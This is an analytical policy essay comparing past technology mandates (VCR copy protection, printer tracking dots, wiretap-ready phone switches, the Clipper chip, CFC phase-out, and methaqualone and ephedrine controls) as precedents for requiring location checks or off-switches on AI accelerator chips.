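Video recorders have a circuit, called automatic gain control, that adjusts the strength of the incoming picture signal. In the 1980s the American company Macrovision used this circuit to hinder copying. It added false pulses to a part of the signal that never appears on screen. The pulses had little effect on televisions, but they made a recorder respond as if the picture were too bright, so the copy came out dim and unsteady.

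Recorders with a different circuit could still make good copies, so Congress outlawed them in 1998. Section 1201(k) of title 17 of the U.S. Code (*Circumvention of copyright protection systems*, 2011) bans making, importing or selling VHS recorders that do not respond to the pulses. Manufacturers had 18 months to comply. The rule applies to Beta recorders only when annual American sales pass 1,000, and to some other rarer formats only when sales pass 20,000.

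The law binds every maker, importer and seller, but a small number of Japanese and Korean companies built most of the machines. Compliance cost them little because most VHS recorders already had the right circuit. Film companies paid Macrovision to put the pulses on their tapes. To protect viewers, Congress barred film companies from blocking the recording of ordinary broadcasts.

The rule was easy to evade, because shops sold "video stabilisers" that removed the copy-protection pulses and older recorders stayed legal. It probably still discouraged casual copying until digital recording replaced tape. A chip mandate could be just as cheap, since Nvidia's recent processors apparently already contain the key that a location check needs. But evasion would matter more, because a film studio can tolerate a few households copying tapes, while one buyer with 50,000 unchecked accelerators could defeat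 the purpose of a chip rule.

### Tracking dots and banknote detection

Printer and copier makers added anti-counterfeiting functions although no American law required them to. Colour copiers had become good enough to forge banknotes, and officials wanted to trace or stop the forgeries. Many colour laser machines now print a faint pattern of yellow dots on every page. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, decoded the dots from one series of Xerox printers and found that they encoded the machine's serial number and the date and time of printing.

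Many copiers, and image-editing programs such as Adobe Photoshop, also detect banknotes and will not process them. A group of central banks developed detection software, which manufacturers adopted voluntarily. Nobody has published a full list of participants, but perhaps twenty companies make colour laser machines, few enough for officials to approach each one. The manufacturers paid to build in the functions, and in return they were less likely to be blamed for forged money or to face a stricter law.

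A user can avoid the dots by printing in black and white. In 2018 researchers in Dresden released software that hides the code among extra dots. Professional counterfeiters can use printing presses, which have neither function. No public figures show how many forgeries the functions prevented.

Few users objected to the dots because few knew about them. Buyers of accelerators would be more likely to find a hidden function, because they spend hundreds of millions of dollars and employ engineers who can look for one. China's internet regulator has already questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors. The six designers outside China are few enough to make an informal deal, but any of them could leave it, and customers would have no published rule to challenge in court.

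### Wiretap functions in telephone switches

The American government used both compulsion and payment for telephone switches. Police feared that digital networks would make calls harder to tap, and Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act in October 1994. The law makes phone companies responsible for having equipment that can carry out authorised wiretaps (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*, 2004). There were more than a thousand phone companies, but a handful of manufacturers, such as Lucent and Nortel, built most of their switches. The act therefore also requires manufacturers to offer the necessary features at a reasonable price.

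Congress authorised $500 million for changes to equipment installed by the start of 1995. Phone companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Industry representatives sued in 1998 over which equipment counted as already installed, and lost in 2000. A later audit by the Inspector General found that the FBI spent nearly all the money, almost $452 million over ten years, on licences for the manufacturers' software. One payment to a switch maker could make the software available to every phone company that used its switches.

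The phone companies still had to activate the software, and nobody required them to report whether they had. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General said that neither the FBI nor the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, knew how many switches complied. The FBI also could not show how much the delays had hurt its surveillance. A chip regulator would face the same problem if designers supplied a function and thousands of data centres decided whether to turn it on. Firmware that runs the function by default would avoid that problem.

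Criminals could escape some surveillance by encrypting their own messages, which the act does not require phone companies to decode. Calls also moved to the internet, and the FCC gave broadband companies and internet phone services until May 2007 to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

Intruders have used this kind of access too. In 2004 and 2005, someone secretly activated the wiretap software in Ericsson switches at Vodafone Greece and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. The American act did not apply in Greece, but the switches had a similar function. In 2024, American officials said that hackers linked to China had broken into US phone companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders.

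The wiretap case is a reason not to build in more power than the regulator needs. An intruder who got into a location-check system for accelerators would learn where the chips were, but one who got control of a remote off-switch could shut down data centres.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip relied on government purchases; no law required anyone else to buy it. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls on ordinary phone lines, originally priced at $1,295, according to Gizmodo's *The Short Life and Humiliating Death of the Clipper Chip* (2023). The FBI worried that criminals would use it, and the government proposed putting Clipper into such devices instead. Clipper also encrypted calls, but two government agencies would each keep half of every chip's key so that police with legal authority could listen.

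Supply was highly concentrated, with Mykotronx designing the chip and VLSI Technology making it, at $26 for a programmed one, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. In an FBI briefing released by the privacy group EPIC (1993), officials expected AT&T to make 9,000 devices for the government by April 1993. At a little over $1,000 each, those devices were worth only about $9 million.

Hardly anyone else bought the device. Most of the government's units sat unopened in storage for over ten years, according to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, and AT&T sold the division that made them. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the cryptographer Blaze recalls people objecting at the time that criminals had no reason to use encryption the government had announced it could read, and that companies would soon be able to encrypt in software without buying special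 chips.

Blaze showed in 1994 that buyers could also keep the encryption and get around the police access. Each device sent a data field that let police identify the key, and the receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit code. A random forgery had a 1 in 2¹⁶ chance of passing, so a computer would need about 65,000 tries on average to find one that worked.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control* lists other explanations for the end of the policy, including court challenges, opposition in Congress, and companies' fear of losing foreign sales. It finds that earlier research did little to establish how much each mattered. The fear of losing foreign sales resembles the chip industry's current objection to the Chip Security Act.

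Accelerator buyers have less choice than Clipper's buyers had. Other encryption was as good as Clipper and often cheaper, but Chinese accelerators still lag well behind Nvidia's. If Chinese accelerators caught up, an intrusive function could fail as Clipper did.

### CFCs and the firms with substitutes

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once common in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and electronics cleaning. Scientists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer. DuPont then had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Its American share alone put that market's HHI above 2,500. In November 1988, five American companies and several foreign ones made CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, according to staff of the FTC (1988), the US competition agency.

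In September 1987, forty-six countries adopted the Montreal Protocol to halve CFC use by the end of the century (Los Angeles Times, *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*). Governments later tightened this to a complete phase-out. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA 1992) gave past producers and importers allowances that shrank on a schedule. Companies could trade them, but a seller lost 1 percent more than it transferred, so every trade slightly reduced total output. Officials had to monitor only a few producers and the ports rather than every refrigerator.

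The CFC industry at first fought regulation. DuPont changed sides in 1986, and Maxwell and Briscoe attribute the change largely to the company's commercial interests. An American ban on CFCs in spray cans had left factories with too much capacity, and real prices had not risen for more than a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much. Customers could absorb the increase because CFCs, like gallium in a chip, were a small part of the cost of the products they bought.

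Large firms were also best placed to develop the substitutes. DuPont spent about $70 million on this research in the late 1970s and over $45 million in 1989 alone, according to *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005). Small producers could not compete in the new markets.

DuPont said it followed the science, and its scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would damage the ozone layer. It also expected strict American regulation if it did nothing. But it wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition, while the EPA wanted ten. Its profits were also less secure than it had hoped. Congress taxed windfall profits from the remaining CFCs, and electronics companies switched to cleaning with water or stopped cleaning circuit boards altogether. A few multinationals initially controlled the patents on processes for making one family of substitutes, but other firms later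 developed their own, according to C2ES's *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (2015).

Consumers paid through higher prices, and rich countries paid producers in poorer ones to close. India received $82 million from an international fund, according to edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*, and its four main manufacturers were due to stop making CFCs by 2010. China shut its CFC and halon plants nearly three years early with help from the same fund, according to the World Bank (2013).

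Smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists noticed unexpected emissions of one of the gases, and others traced much of them to eastern China. Those emissions later fell, and the phase-out has otherwise been nearly complete.

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a chip agreement that includes China, because rival governments each regulated their own few producers. But chip designers have no equivalent of DuPont's CFC substitutes. DuPont could charge five times as much for those, and adding a location check to a chip would not let Nvidia raise its price that way.

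### Methaqualone, then ephedrine

Methaqualone is the drug in Quaalude, a sleeping pill that Americans widely abused in the 1970s. In 1981 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) estimated that 80 to 90 percent of world production went to the illegal trade, according to Frontline's *The Quaalude Lesson*. Colombian traffickers pressed the pills but could not make the methaqualone powder, which came from factories in West Germany, Austria, Hungary and China.

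Gene Haislip of the DEA visited the countries that produced methaqualone, the drug in Quaaludes, with shipping papers from seized drugs. Domino Theory's *Quaaludes, Fentanyl and the Battle for China's Help on Drugs* recounts that Hungary, then the largest producer, did not use methaqualone itself and agreed to stop making it within days. China had raised its output from 4 to 36 tonnes in a year, all for export. It restricted exports in October 1982, after American newspapers reported its role. Congress banned the legal pill, which one company made, and by 1984 the drug had almost vanished from the American market. The factories received no compensation for their lost sales, and the DEA's expenses were mainly travel and staff time.

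Haislip then tried the same approach on methamphetamine. Nine factories in four countries made most of the world's ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, the drug's main ingredients, according to The Oregonian's *Unnecessary Epidemic* (2004). But these ingredients were also used in cold and asthma remedies, and the American cold-medicine market alone was worth $3 billion.

Drug companies objected to the DEA's first bill in 1986. A trade association appealed to the White House, which arranged a meeting, and the next version exempted finished pills in 31 words, according to Suo (2004), in *Lobbyists and loopholes*. A San Diego prosecutor, Hugh McManus, warned Congress that traffickers would switch to whatever it left out. They did so repeatedly:

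| Control | What it left open | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Records for powder sales, 1989 | Finished pills | A Pittsburgh supplier switched from barrels of powder to barrels of pills |
| Controls on ephedrine pills, 1994–95 | Pseudoephedrine pills | One Pennsylvania company bought 110 tons of pseudoephedrine in under 18 months |
| Licences for pseudoephedrine sellers, 1997 | Suppliers in Canada | Canada's imports rose from 34 to about 140 tonnes a year by 2001 |
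| Police action against Canadian suppliers, 2003 | Suppliers in Mexico | Mexico's imports rose from 66 to 224 tons in five years |

The account of the Canadian operation comes from DEA (2021), and the Mexican figures come from IRE's *Meth crisis moves to Mexico*. The Mexican rise had probably begun before the 2003 operation, so the operation does not fully explain it.

The DEA also had to supervise far more than nine firms. More than 3,000 distributors sought licences in 1997, according to The Oregonian's *Letter of the law becomes law enforcement by letter* (2004). The DEA did less to track sales from the factories, reviewing only their exports to the United States and Mexico. Haislip told Frontline that the industry's influence was in many ways legitimate, but that he had been wrong to accept the exemption for pills. The process looks like corrosive capture, although the companies were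 also defending a medicine that millions of people used.

The controls did work for short periods. Around 1995, the DEA and foreign governments blocked or seized 170 to 200 tons of ephedrine in 18 months, about a sixth of annual world production. The average purity of street methamphetamine fell from over 70 percent to 40 to 50 percent, and the number of patients in treatment fell by 18 percent in Oregon and 22 percent in Washington. These figures come from The Oregonian, which Willamette Week's *Meth Madness* accused of manufacturing an epidemic. That criticism is more about the size of the problem than the fall in purity.

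The United States then limited shop sales between 2004 and 2006. Methamphetamine use declined for a few years, then rose by 195 percent between 2010 and 2018, according to *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder*. By then Mexican producers had largely switched to a recipe that needs no ephedrine.

Accelerators resemble ephedrine more than methaqualone because most of them go to lawful buyers, who would object to losing them. Chinese companies have also used similar loopholes, buying high-bandwidth memory inside decoy processors and renting chips that they could not import. Chipmakers are in a stronger position in one respect, because a buyer they refuse cannot switch to an easier way of making a leading-edge processor.

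### What the outcomes have in common

| Case | Firms at the point of control | Supply outside the rule | Gain for those firms | Harmless uses at risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video recorders | A modest number | Minor | Little, at low cost | Few | Lasted until tape died out |
| Printers | Perhaps 20 | Minor | Less blame for forgeries | Few | Widely adopted, effect unknown |
| Telephone switches | A handful of makers | Encrypted messages | About $450 million | Few, but privacy at risk | Installed, compliance unknown |
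| Clipper | 2 | Other encryption | Government orders | Private calls | Abandoned |
| CFCs | 5 in the US, several abroad | Smuggling, hidden plants | Costlier substitutes | Many, but replaceable | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Methaqualone | Factories in at least 4 countries | Little after China joined | None | Few | Nearly gone from the US by 1984 |
| Ephedrine | 9 factories, over 3,000 distributors | Canada, Mexico, new recipe | None | Many | Short-lived successes |

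This table can't be used to estimate a success rate, because these cases are famous for having gone unusually well or badly, and failed proposals that never reached a manufacturer are missing. The cases are more useful for comparing how mandates succeed or fail.

The number of firms does not explain which mandates succeeded. Clipper involved the fewest firms and failed, and methaqualone and ephedrine both came from a few factories but the controls on them had different results. The availability of outside supply explains more, since the methaqualone campaign succeeded only after China joined it, while each ephedrine control left another source available. Users' resistance mattered most where they had alternatives, as Clipper's buyers did.

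CFC controls were helped by the fact that the regulated firms benefited, but the methaqualone factories stopped production without gaining anything. Those factories had few lawful customers to defend them. Makers of cold remedies had millions, which gave their lobbyists a good argument against controls. Video recorders and printers also had many lawful users, but their mandates barely affected ordinary use.

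A mandate on the leading accelerator designers would now leave buyers few alternatives, since Huawei's output is a few percent of Nvidia's. The designers would gain little from a mandate unless a government paid them, as the FBI paid the switch makers. Almost all their customers are lawful, so there are better precedents for a function that doesn't interfere with those customers' work than for a rule that denies them chips. A location check could be such a function, but a remote off-switch, which many buyers would resist, would be closer to the Clipper chip.
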